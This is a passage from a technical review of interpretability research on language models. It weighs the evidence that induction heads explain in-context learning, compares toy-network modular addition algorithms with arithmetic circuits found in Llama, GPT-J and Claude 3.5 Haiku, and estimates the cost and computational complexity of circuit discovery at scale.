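| The known mechanism should improve later predictions | Weak | – | – |
| Small and large models look alike on these measures | – | – | Analogy |
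| **Overall** | **Strong, causal** | **Medium, causal** | **Medium, correlational** |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rated the evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, as strong in both groups of small models and medium in large ones.

The best evidence comes from removing heads. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the loss difference. MLP layers complicate the result because they can interact with attention heads. No heads were removed from the large models.

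For the second argument, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous position's key into the current one:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

The model learns a number s between 0 and 1 for each head. B's key can then include information about A without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, acquired it, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual.

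The examples of abstract behaviour come from the 13-billion-parameter model. One head processed lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the first word was a month or a colour, the second was an animal or a fruit, and the number depended on the combination. At each colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines with the same combination. Another head attended to the matching words in translations of a sentence. Both heads also passed the random-sequence tests, although the translation head's copying score was only 0.20. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads follow a looser version of the same rule, in which they find something similar to A and predict something similar to what followed it. These examples make a broad role for induction heads plausible, but a few chosen heads can't show how much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

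### Why shared timing is not enough

Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the loss difference in the models with more than one layer rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. These changes are very unlikely to have coincided by chance in so many models.

They could, however, have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this may be when a model learns to combine heads in different layers, which would enable induction and other mechanisms at once. The modified one-layer models count against this explanation at small sizes, because they improved without a second layer of heads to combine. But a large model has many more heads and could form several useful combinations at the same time. Timing is also harder to establish for the large models, because Olsson and colleagues had only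 about 15 checkpoints for each. The number of training steps doubled between most checkpoints, so very few fell inside the window.

Even if induction heads caused the whole initial improvement in in-context learning, they might not be responsible for in-context learning at the end of training. The model keeps getting better at predicting the 50th token, so predicting the 500th token better by the same margin may require new mechanisms.

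### Induction heads in a 66-billion-parameter model

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, 2022) looked for induction heads in OPT-66B, which has 4,608 attention heads. They used 14 tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning, with zero, one or five examples in the prompt. They ranked the heads by a gradient-based estimate of how much each affected the loss on the correct answer, then removed them in steps of 10%, starting with the least important.

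Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were removed. For MLP layers, the limit was much lower, at about 20% with no examples in the prompt and 10% with examples.

Some heads in the upper half of the network scored highly on both prefix matching and copying, so heads that behave like induction heads exist at this size. These heads overlapped with the ones that mattered for the tasks. Removing the least important 20% of heads kept most of the model's total prefix-matching score, which fell steeply only once more than 40% were removed. The heads that mattered when the prompt contained examples also generally had higher prefix-matching scores than the heads that mattered without examples.

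This overlap is weak evidence of how much of in-context learning the induction heads explain. About 1,400 heads remain after the removal of 70%, and these could include the induction heads even if the model doesn't rely on them for these tasks. Removing the induction heads as a group would measure their share, but Bansal and colleagues did not do this. OPT-66B also dates from 2022 and is far from a frontier model in 2026.

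### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025) ran that test on 12 models, from Pythia with 70 million parameters to Llama 2 with 7 billion. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital.

Finding function-vector heads starts with averaging each head's output over many prompts for the same task. The average then replaces the head's output on a prompt whose answers have been shuffled, so that its examples no longer show the task. A head's function-vector score is how much this replacement raises the model's score for the correct answer.

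In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both function-vector and induction scores, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing induction heads could therefore do damage by removing function-vector heads too.

Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They mean-ablated 1% to 20% of heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either group had a similar effect,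 so studying that model alone would have been misleading about the larger ones.

In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, the opposite of the result for few-shot learning. The gap shrank as models grew. Because the same kind of ablation did affect the loss difference, it is also less likely that spare induction heads compensated for the removed ones in few-shot learning.

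Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same pattern in three 3-billion-parameter models, and their results by token position help explain it. The damage from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. If removing function-vector heads raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, for example, the difference in loss between the two positions doesn't change, so this measure doesn't detect those heads' contribution. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even for predicting late tokens.

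The share also depends on how developers build a model. Besides the ordinary model, Kapl and colleagues trained one that started with four layers and grew by copying blocks of layers, and another that ran one block of layers twice. Both relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model, for both few-shot learning and later-token prediction. In the grown model, ten of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. So two models of similar size can both have induction heads but rely on them to different degrees.

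### Training without the incentive to copy

Removing heads from a trained model can't show whether the model needed them while it was learning. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the training instead. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens, with and without a rule they call Hapax. Under this rule, when a pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, the second token of the repeat doesn't count towards the loss. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, for example, the model isn't trained to predict "Dursley" when the pair appears again. The rule excluded 31.7% of tokens from the loss.

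By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. To check whether training on fewer tokens caused the difference, Şahin and colleagues trained a control model with the same number of positions excluded at random. At step 5,000, the control model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model.

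They then tested few-shot learning on 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the examples, such as translating a word. In some of these tasks, several questions have the same answer, so the correct one can appear in the prompt by chance. With such prompts included, average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for the Hapax model. Without them, it was 15.1% for the ordinary model and 22.1% for the Hapax model. Few-shot learning appeared at about the same time in both models, and function-vector heads still developed in the Hapax model.

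The Hapax model had become less likely to repeat text, which helps when the correct answer is never in the prompt, so its higher score of 22.1% doesn't necessarily mean that it was better at learning tasks. The fall in the ordinary model's score does suggest that some apparent few-shot learning is copying. On tasks where the answer is always in the prompt, the Hapax model did worse in all but one of the cases where the difference was significant. Induction heads probably explain a substantial part of performance on tasks of this kind.

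The experiment also weakens the argument from timing. In the Hapax model, the loss difference got worse during training even though few-shot learning developed. When Şahin and colleagues measured the difference only at positions that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to reflect copying much more than few-shot learning.

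The results show that few-shot learning can begin with much weaker induction, but not that it would develop as far as it does with normal induction. About a third of the copying ability survived, and one head still had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 heads in the ordinary model. Accuracy was low in both models, and the largest model tested had 2.8 billion parameters. Training also stopped at step 19,900, soon after step 16,000, when function-vector heads typically appeared in the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt studied.

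### Removing one head, one layer or every induction head

Even copying doesn't depend on induction heads alone. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tested eight open models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, none larger than 1.4 billion parameters. All had heads with prefix-matching scores between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 expected for a random head. In three models, zeroing the top head's output reduced performance on a synthetic copying task significantly more than removing random heads did. The effect was weak or non-significant in the GPT-2 family.

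Saldaña Ulloa also removed the MLP in the same layer as the top head, and this did about as much damage as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. A causal effect on copying is therefore not enough to show that the head is the main explanation. The result doesn't show that the MLP performs induction, because an MLP in that model has about 16 times as many parameters as one head, and removing it may disrupt processing that nearly every task needs.

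Removing a single head can also understate what induction heads do together. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) removed a group of connected heads from GPT-2 small, including all five of its induction heads, and this reduced the model's in-context copying by 94.7%. The group also contained two name-mover heads, so some of the effect may not come from induction.

In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing every induction head reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting structured synthetic sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model also got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads clearly explain much of in-context learning for this kind of pattern, though the larger model seems to have had some other way to predict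 it.

### The best case for induction heads

One can object that these tests define induction heads too narrowly. Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models match and copy similar things, not just identical tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found heads that fit this idea. These concept-level induction heads copy whole words or phrases rather than single tokens, and models rely on them for tasks such as word-level translation. With the ordinary induction heads removed, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

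Counting both kinds as induction heads would increase the share of in-context learning they explain. But it would also change the claim, because the explanation of the two-layer model covers only exact matches, not how a large model recognises that two different words have the same meaning, which may be the harder part of the task.

The comparison with function-vector heads is also somewhat uneven. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot tasks, though mostly not the tasks in the final test, and chose induction heads by where they attend in random text, so it is not surprising that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot learning. They also spared the top function-vector heads when ablating induction heads, so any head with both functions counts only towards the function-vector account. The more informative result is that the remaining induction heads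 mattered about as little as random heads.

Induction heads may have contributed most to in-context learning during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000, when few-shot accuracy also began to improve. Many heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads, and they conjecture that induction is an early stage of the function-vector mechanism. If so, a model could need induction heads to develop in-context learning, even though removing them from the finished model does little harm.

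The Hapax experiment is evidence against the strongest version of this idea, since few-shot learning developed without the usual sudden growth of induction heads. A weaker version is still plausible, because some prefix matching remained and may have been enough for few-shot learning. Prefix matching may also be hard to eliminate. When Şahin and colleagues inserted activations containing previous-token information into an untrained network, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, so some heads tend slightly towards prefix matching before any training.

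A stronger test would suppress the prefix-matching attention pattern itself throughout training, while leaving previous-token heads intact. If function-vector heads still developed normally, induction would not be a necessary step towards them. If they developed late or not at all, the two-head circuit would help explain how large models acquire few-shot learning, but it still wouldn't describe how they perform it once trained.

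## Addition in toy networks and in language models

Researchers have formulas for how some toy networks add. Language models add too, so researchers can look for the same algorithms inside a much larger model. The toy networks do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. For example, 7 + 8 = 3 on a 12-hour clock.

### The clock

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call its method the clock. It has three steps, where p is the modulus, k is a whole number that sets the frequency, and w = 2πk/p:

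1. Represent each number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. Add the angles of a and b by multiplying their coordinates:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. Give each possible answer c the logit cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c equals a + b modulo p.

With p = 12 and k = 1, each increase of 1 adds 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240 degrees. The angles add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, so the answer is 3. In step 2, the cosine is 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the sine is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is the point at 90 degrees.

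A single frequency leaves little margin between the correct answer and the closest wrong ones. Modulo 113 with k = 1, the correct answer gets a logit of 1 and its neighbours get 0.998. The closest wrong answers differ between frequencies, so networks widen this margin by adding up the logits from several frequencies. Schiffman's networks kept adding frequencies as training continued.

Other toy networks use similar waves. In a small network that looks up two variables and adds their values, a and b, *Assign and Add* (2026) found that the input to each neuron was almost exactly the sum of one wave in a and one in b. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tested whether networks rely on such waves by keeping only five Fourier components of the variation in an MLP's activations, and concluded that they do. Neither result shows how a network gets from two separate waves to the angle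 of the sum, and there is more than one way to do this.

### The pizza

The clock has to multiply values from a by values from b. Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use another algorithm, the pizza, which starts by adding the two points:

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

sin(wa) + sin(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × sin(w(a + b)/2)

For 7 + 8, the result points to the average angle, 225 degrees. Doubling that gives 450 degrees, so the answer is again 3. For 1 + 2, the average is 45 degrees, on the opposite side of the circle, and doubling it gives 90 degrees. The network therefore has to treat opposite points alike, which it can do by taking absolute values.

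The drawback is the factor 2 cos(w(a − b)/2), which makes the signal weaker when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. These three sums have the same answer:

| Sum modulo 12 | Angle between the numbers | Strength of the clock's signal | Strength of the pizza's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 | 30° | 1 | 1.93 |
| 6 + 9 | 90° | 1 | 1.41 |
| 5 + 10 | 150° | 1 | 0.52 |

Opposite numbers such as 1 and 7 cancel completely, so the network needs another frequency to add them.

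Zhong and colleagues also use this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. They group the logits of correct answers by a − b. If the logits depend strongly on this difference, the network is using the pizza algorithm, and if they hardly depend on it, the network is using the clock algorithm. A second measure compares the gradients of the output with respect to the two input embeddings. The pizza algorithm adds the embeddings before doing anything else, so these gradients should be the same.

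Both algorithms start from numbers arranged in circles, as *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) points out, so finding the circles doesn't show which one a network uses. Changing only a network's width or the strength of its attention can switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Many networks also run several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel. If such similar toy networks can use different algorithms, a language model with circular number features could easily use neither.

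### Ordinary addition is a different task

In ordinary addition, 7 + 8 is 15, but 15 and 3 have the same angle on a circle with a period of 12. Using circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 together separates more numbers, but 14 and 114 still have the same angle on all of them. A language model therefore also needs some measure of size, which the modular network doesn't need.

Training on ordinary addition doesn't necessarily produce circles. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained 300-million-parameter transformers only on sums. When the numbers went up to 999 and each was a single token, the number features varied with the random seed and the training method, and a linear probe could not recover the last digit. When the numbers had up to nine digits, split into tokens of three, features with periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared reliably. This is because each output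 token is then a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry, so the longer sums involve modular addition, which the shorter ones don't.

Besides the modular network, transformers trained on multi-digit addition are another toy model available for comparison. *Clustering and Alignment* cites work by Quirke and Barez on these transformers, which split the task into parallel streams for different digits.

### Number helices

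Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models use a form of the clock algorithm. They tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively.

They approximated each number's activations with nine values: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call this a generalised helix. To test it in GPT-J, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the helix's approximation of the activations for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, which is 86% of the 8.34 increase from patching in the real activations. A polynomial with nine terms raised it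 by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the result isn't due to the formula's flexibility.

They then traced the computation through GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. With 1% of the neurons intact and the rest mean-ablated, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts. Replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted waves kept about 75% of the performance.

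This is good evidence for the representation, but it doesn't establish that the models use the clock algorithm. The pizza algorithm would also turn circles for a and b into a circle for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the clock's multiplication formulas, but they could not isolate that computation, and they note that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it in the toy network either. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for a + b explained less than in the other two models.

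### A collection of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They concluded that the models combine many simple rules rather than using a single algorithm. One neuron, for example, raises the logits of numbers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction lies in that range. Other neurons respond when the first operand is even.

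In Llama 3 8B, the circuit for the four basic operations had a faithfulness of 0.96, and about 200 neurons in each of its middle and late layers were enough to do the arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. In all four models, removing neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem did much more damage than removing equally many neurons for rules that didn't apply.

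The 0.96 is the share that the circuit explains, and the rules could explain less. A neuron counted as following a rule if its activity overlapped with the rule by more than 60%, and the researchers chose the rules by looking at activity patterns. The ablations show that the neurons matter on the problems where they are active. That would also be true if the neurons were parts of a rotation, because a neuron that tracks even numbers on a circle with a period of 2 matters most when the number is even.

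### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced its MLP neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, traced how these features influence each other, and grouped related ones by hand.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for "about 36 plus about 60" that lead to "about 92". The other finds that the last digit is 5, using a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that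 ends in 5. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1.

The table feature is also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

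This is the only one of these accounts that covers a production model, but it doesn't measure what share of the model's additions work this way. The researchers say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successful cases.

### Separate circuits for separate digits

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that models handle the units, tens and hundreds digits with largely different MLP neurons. In their example, a model computes 347 + 231 = 578. Replacing the activations of its neurons for the units digit with those from 261 + 512 = 773 changes only the last digit of the answer, giving 573.

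| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |

The table shows how often such a swap produced exactly the intended answer to an addition problem. The success rate is much lower in the largest model, perhaps because it has more redundancy. The three groups are also large, with about 60% of the MLP neurons per layer in Llama 3 8B.

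These sums involved no carrying, so each digit of the answer depended only on the digits in the same column. The swaps show that models keep information about different digits fairly separate, as Quirke and Barez's toy networks do, but they don't show how a model computes whether to carry. A supplementary experiment on Llama 3 8B suggests that the model uses the same mechanisms for sums with carries.

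### A verdict at each level

Some of the disagreement between these accounts is only about vocabulary. A feature for the last digit is a feature with a period of 10, and a rough estimate of size resembles the straight part of the helix. The table compares the language models with the toy network at three levels:

| Level | Does the toy network match? | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic number features | Yes, but decimal notation could explain this | 671 billion parameters for their presence, 12 billion for their causal role |
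| Combining the two numbers | Unknown | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Whole algorithm | No, though some steps may be similar | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

### Periods that come from decimal notation

In decimal counting, the last digit repeats every 10 numbers, and even and odd numbers alternate. A model that has to write the correct last digit benefits from tracking these patterns, whether it rotates angles, looks up digit pairs or adds in columns. But the toy network adds modulo a prime such as 113, where every frequency works equally well.

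Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in text. They replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same. The peaks remained, but a linear probe could no longer read a number's last digit from its embedding. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a larger peak at 10 than the transformer, yet the probe also failed on it. So a peak alone doesn't show that a model has a usable feature for the last digit, or that it rotates anything.

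Models trained on six-digit addition in base 10 learned remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, while models trained in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. These moduli depend on the base used to write the numbers, so finding remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 in two models is very weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

How much a model relies on periodic features is more informative. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) located the subspace that carries numerical information in two models and intervened on its directions, starting with those most similar to periodic features. These directions recovered most of the full subspace's effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but less than half of it in Gemma 4 12B. Results from Llama about periodic features may therefore not apply to newer models of similar size. One possible reason for the difference is that the earlier Gemma 2 reads numbers one digit at a time, and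 Gemma 4 may do the same.

### Eight months after July

Asking a language model which month comes eight months after July gives it the same task as the toy network, modular addition. The answer is March, because 7 + 8 = 3 modulo 12. Language models also represent the months in a circle, so they could answer by rotating July eight steps around it.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't do this. They trained linear maps to find the subspaces that carry the answers to month questions and ordinary sums. They then patched the content of these subspaces from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, and the model answered 14, which is 6 plus 8, August's number in the year. Across all month questions, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with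 a month.

The patched model also distinguished 9 from 21, which a circle with 12 positions could not do because both correspond to September. The model therefore seems to add the numbers and then convert the sum to a month. For questions it had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", patching still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. Many of its mistakes therefore occur during the conversion.

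Decimal circles would explain the answers that were 100 too high. Feucht and colleagues found features for the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods all divide 100, so adding 100 to the sum leaves the features unchanged.

Patching in the other direction also worked. Activations from 6 + 8 made the model answer "February" to a month question. These patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. This is strong evidence that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't use the toy network's algorithm for the task the toy network learned. The toy network wraps around 12 while adding, whereas Llama adds first and wraps afterwards.

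### How the two numbers are combined

Llama could still use a clock with decimal periods to calculate the 14. The best evidence about this step comes from 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with different periods, and each group writes to the circle that has the same period.

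Llama's MLP neurons multiply two values computed from their input, called the gate and the up projection. This could supply the products that the clock requires. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons used one value for each of the two numbers being added. For example, one neuron's gate was active when the hour was a multiple of 5, and its up projection was active when the number of hours to add was one more than a multiple of 5.

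One can describe this neuron either as multiplying two waves with a period of 5 or as a table entry that covers 4 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. Both descriptions fit, so the activity pattern alone can't show whether the model uses a clock or a table. In ordinary addition, all 28 neurons responded to both numbers through both readings, which makes the computation harder to separate into steps.

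The test that separates the clock from the pizza in toy networks would also help here. The sums 3 + 4, 2 + 5 and 1 + 6 all end in 7. On a circle with a period of 10, the pizza would produce signals of strength 1.90, 1.18 and 0 for these sums, while the clock would produce equal signals. Researchers could measure the signal just after layer 18, using many two-digit sums with these last digits. If the model used a table of digit pairs instead, there would be no reason to expect the strength to follow the pizza's pattern.

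### An intervention that would separate the accounts

Two further experiments would distinguish between rotation, a last-digit table combined with a rough estimate of size, and the column method taught in school. In the first, the researcher takes 39 + 51 = 90 and changes the last digit of the first number from 9 to 0 on the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but leaves the circles with longer periods and the estimate of size unchanged.

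Column addition that gets its carry from the last digits would now calculate 0 + 1 = 1 and 3 + 5 = 8, giving 81. A method that combines a rough estimate with the last digit would give 91, because the estimate would still be about 90 and the last digit would be 1. Rotation would also give 91, because the short circles would give a last digit of 1, while the longest circle and the straight part of the helix would still give about 90.

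The second experiment distinguishes rotation from table lookup. The researcher removes the neurons that respond most strongly to last digits of 6 and 9, then tests 36 + 59 and 37 + 58. Both sums are 95, but they use different table entries.

| Experiment | Rotation | Table and rough size | Column addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 + 51 with the 9 changed to 0 | 91 | 91 | 81 |
| 36 + 59 and 37 + 58 without the neurons for 6 + 9 | Similar damage to both | Wrong last digit only for 36 + 59 | Wrong last digit only for 36 + 59 |

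The first experiment needs a control in which all three accounts agree. Changing the 2 in 32 + 51 to 0 should give 81 under each account. If the model still answers 83, the intervention did not change the information the model uses, and the result for 39 + 51 means little. The second experiment needs a control that removes the same number of neurons for another pair of digits. If the damage declines gradually as the digits get further from 6 and 9, rotation and the table may be two approximate descriptions of the same neurons.

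## What mechanistic analysis of a large model costs

The tests proposed for addition require only a few interventions, but someone first has to find the right neurons. In a large model, this search requires computation, researchers' time and access to the model's activations. Computation is the easiest of these to estimate and, so far, the easiest to reduce.

### Counting the experiments

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 144 × 143 ÷ 2 = 10,296 pairs. Larger models have many more heads, and each experiment on them also takes more compute, because running a model on one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. The last two columns show the compute needed to ablate every head, or every pair of heads, relative to GPT-2 small.

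| Model | Heads | Pairs | Cost for heads | Cost for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 144 | 10,296 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 523,776 | 160 | 1,150 |
| Chinchilla (70B) | 5,120 | 13,104,640 | 20,000 | 720,000 |

The computation required is more manageable than these ratios suggest. Suppose each experiment uses 128 prompts of 100 tokens, and a chip performs 400 trillion operations per second. Ablating each head in DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla would then take about 6 chip-hours, and ablating each pair would take about 16,000. Ablating each set of three would take 28 million chip-hours, or 12 days on 100,000 chips.

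Brute-force search is infeasible for larger groups of heads. GPT-2 small has eleven name-mover heads, counting backups, and Chinchilla has about 10³³ possible sets of eleven heads.

Researchers who want to know how heads are connected also have many more connections to consider in a larger model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components and Pythia-2.8B has about 1.6 million, if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately.

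### Scoring every connection at once

Gradient-based attribution, which Tigges and colleagues used to narrow their search in Pythia, scores all these connections together. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence and on the corrupted one, which gives every component's output in both cases. A backward pass then gives the gradient of the logit difference with respect to every component's input. For a connection from a sender to a receiver, the estimate is the inner product of two vectors:

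effect of patching ≈ (sender's corrupted output − sender's original output) · gradient at the receiver's input

Their version averages the gradient over several points between the two sentences. With five points, the whole search takes about as much compute as 17 forward passes, counting each backward pass as roughly two forward passes. The total is the same whether the search covers 32,491 connections or 1.6 million.

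Using gradients reduces accuracy, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John" according to the difference between two scores, which is 8 in the original run and −8 after patching. Its attention to "Mary" falls from 99.97% to 0.03%. But the attention starts so close to its maximum that the gradient there is almost zero, and the estimated fall is only half a percentage point. Averaging the gradient over five evenly spaced points between 8 and −8 gives an estimate of 105 percentage points, close to the actual fall of almost 100.

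Averaging doesn't reveal idle backup heads, so even after making a shortlist with attribution and patching it exactly, the researcher has to remove the main heads and repeat the search. Even Congruity, which doesn't need a minimal circuit, depends on such a search to find components that are safe to alter.

### Finding a circuit is hard, checking one is easier

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, for many versions of the problem of finding small circuits, no efficient algorithm always works unless some standard assumptions in computer science are false. They studied multilayer perceptrons and treated each neuron as a unit. In one version, the algorithm receives a network, one input and a size limit, and must find a circuit within the limit that produces the network's output by itself.

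This problem is NP-complete, so a method that solved every case in polynomial time would also solve thousands of other problems that people believe are intractable. It remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit is allowed to exceed the smallest one by a fixed number of neurons. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder.

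These worst-case results rule out a fast method guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network, but trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. Researchers can also translate the single-input version into the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete too but has solvers that often work well in practice.

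A circuit is easy to find if it only has to reproduce the output and contain at least one neuron known to be indispensable to doing so. A researcher can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. This takes at most 1,000 tests in a network with 1,000 neurons. The circuit may still contain many useless neurons, which is how Adolfi and colleagues explain the mixed results of automatic methods that delete one component after another.

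Testing a short list of heads for redundancy is also feasible. Eleven suspected name-mover and backup heads have 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible combinations, regardless of how many other heads the model has.

A proposed circuit is quick to check on known inputs, even if it was very hard to find. A researcher comparing two models can therefore look for a circuit in the small model and then test for it in the large one. This saves no work if the large model works differently, but the researcher finds that out quickly.

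### Seventy billion parameters in 2023

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the usual circuit analysis methods on Chinchilla. They used multiple-choice questions from six topics in MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. The model has to work out which option is right and then give its letter, and they studied only the second step.

Lieberum and colleagues could not have used a smaller model. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, but the 7-billion-parameter version did so only 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The smaller model reached 32% when scored on the text of the answers, so it could identify some answers but could not connect them to letters. The researchers suspect this is because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data. If so, one could train a small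 model to do the task, but it might learn a different method.

The computation was manageable. Each component adds its output to the final activation vector, so one run per prompt was enough to calculate the direct effects of all 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers. Across 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. Patching all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance on the first question's answer.

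The most interesting of the 45 were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right answer's letter and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues could compress these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without any loss of performance. They guessed that the three dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the prompts:

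| Change to the prompt | Result with the three-dimensional version |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters instead of A, B, C, D | Recovers only a third to half of the loss |
| Numbers 1 to 4 instead of letters | The model itself does poorly, and these heads seem not to contribute |

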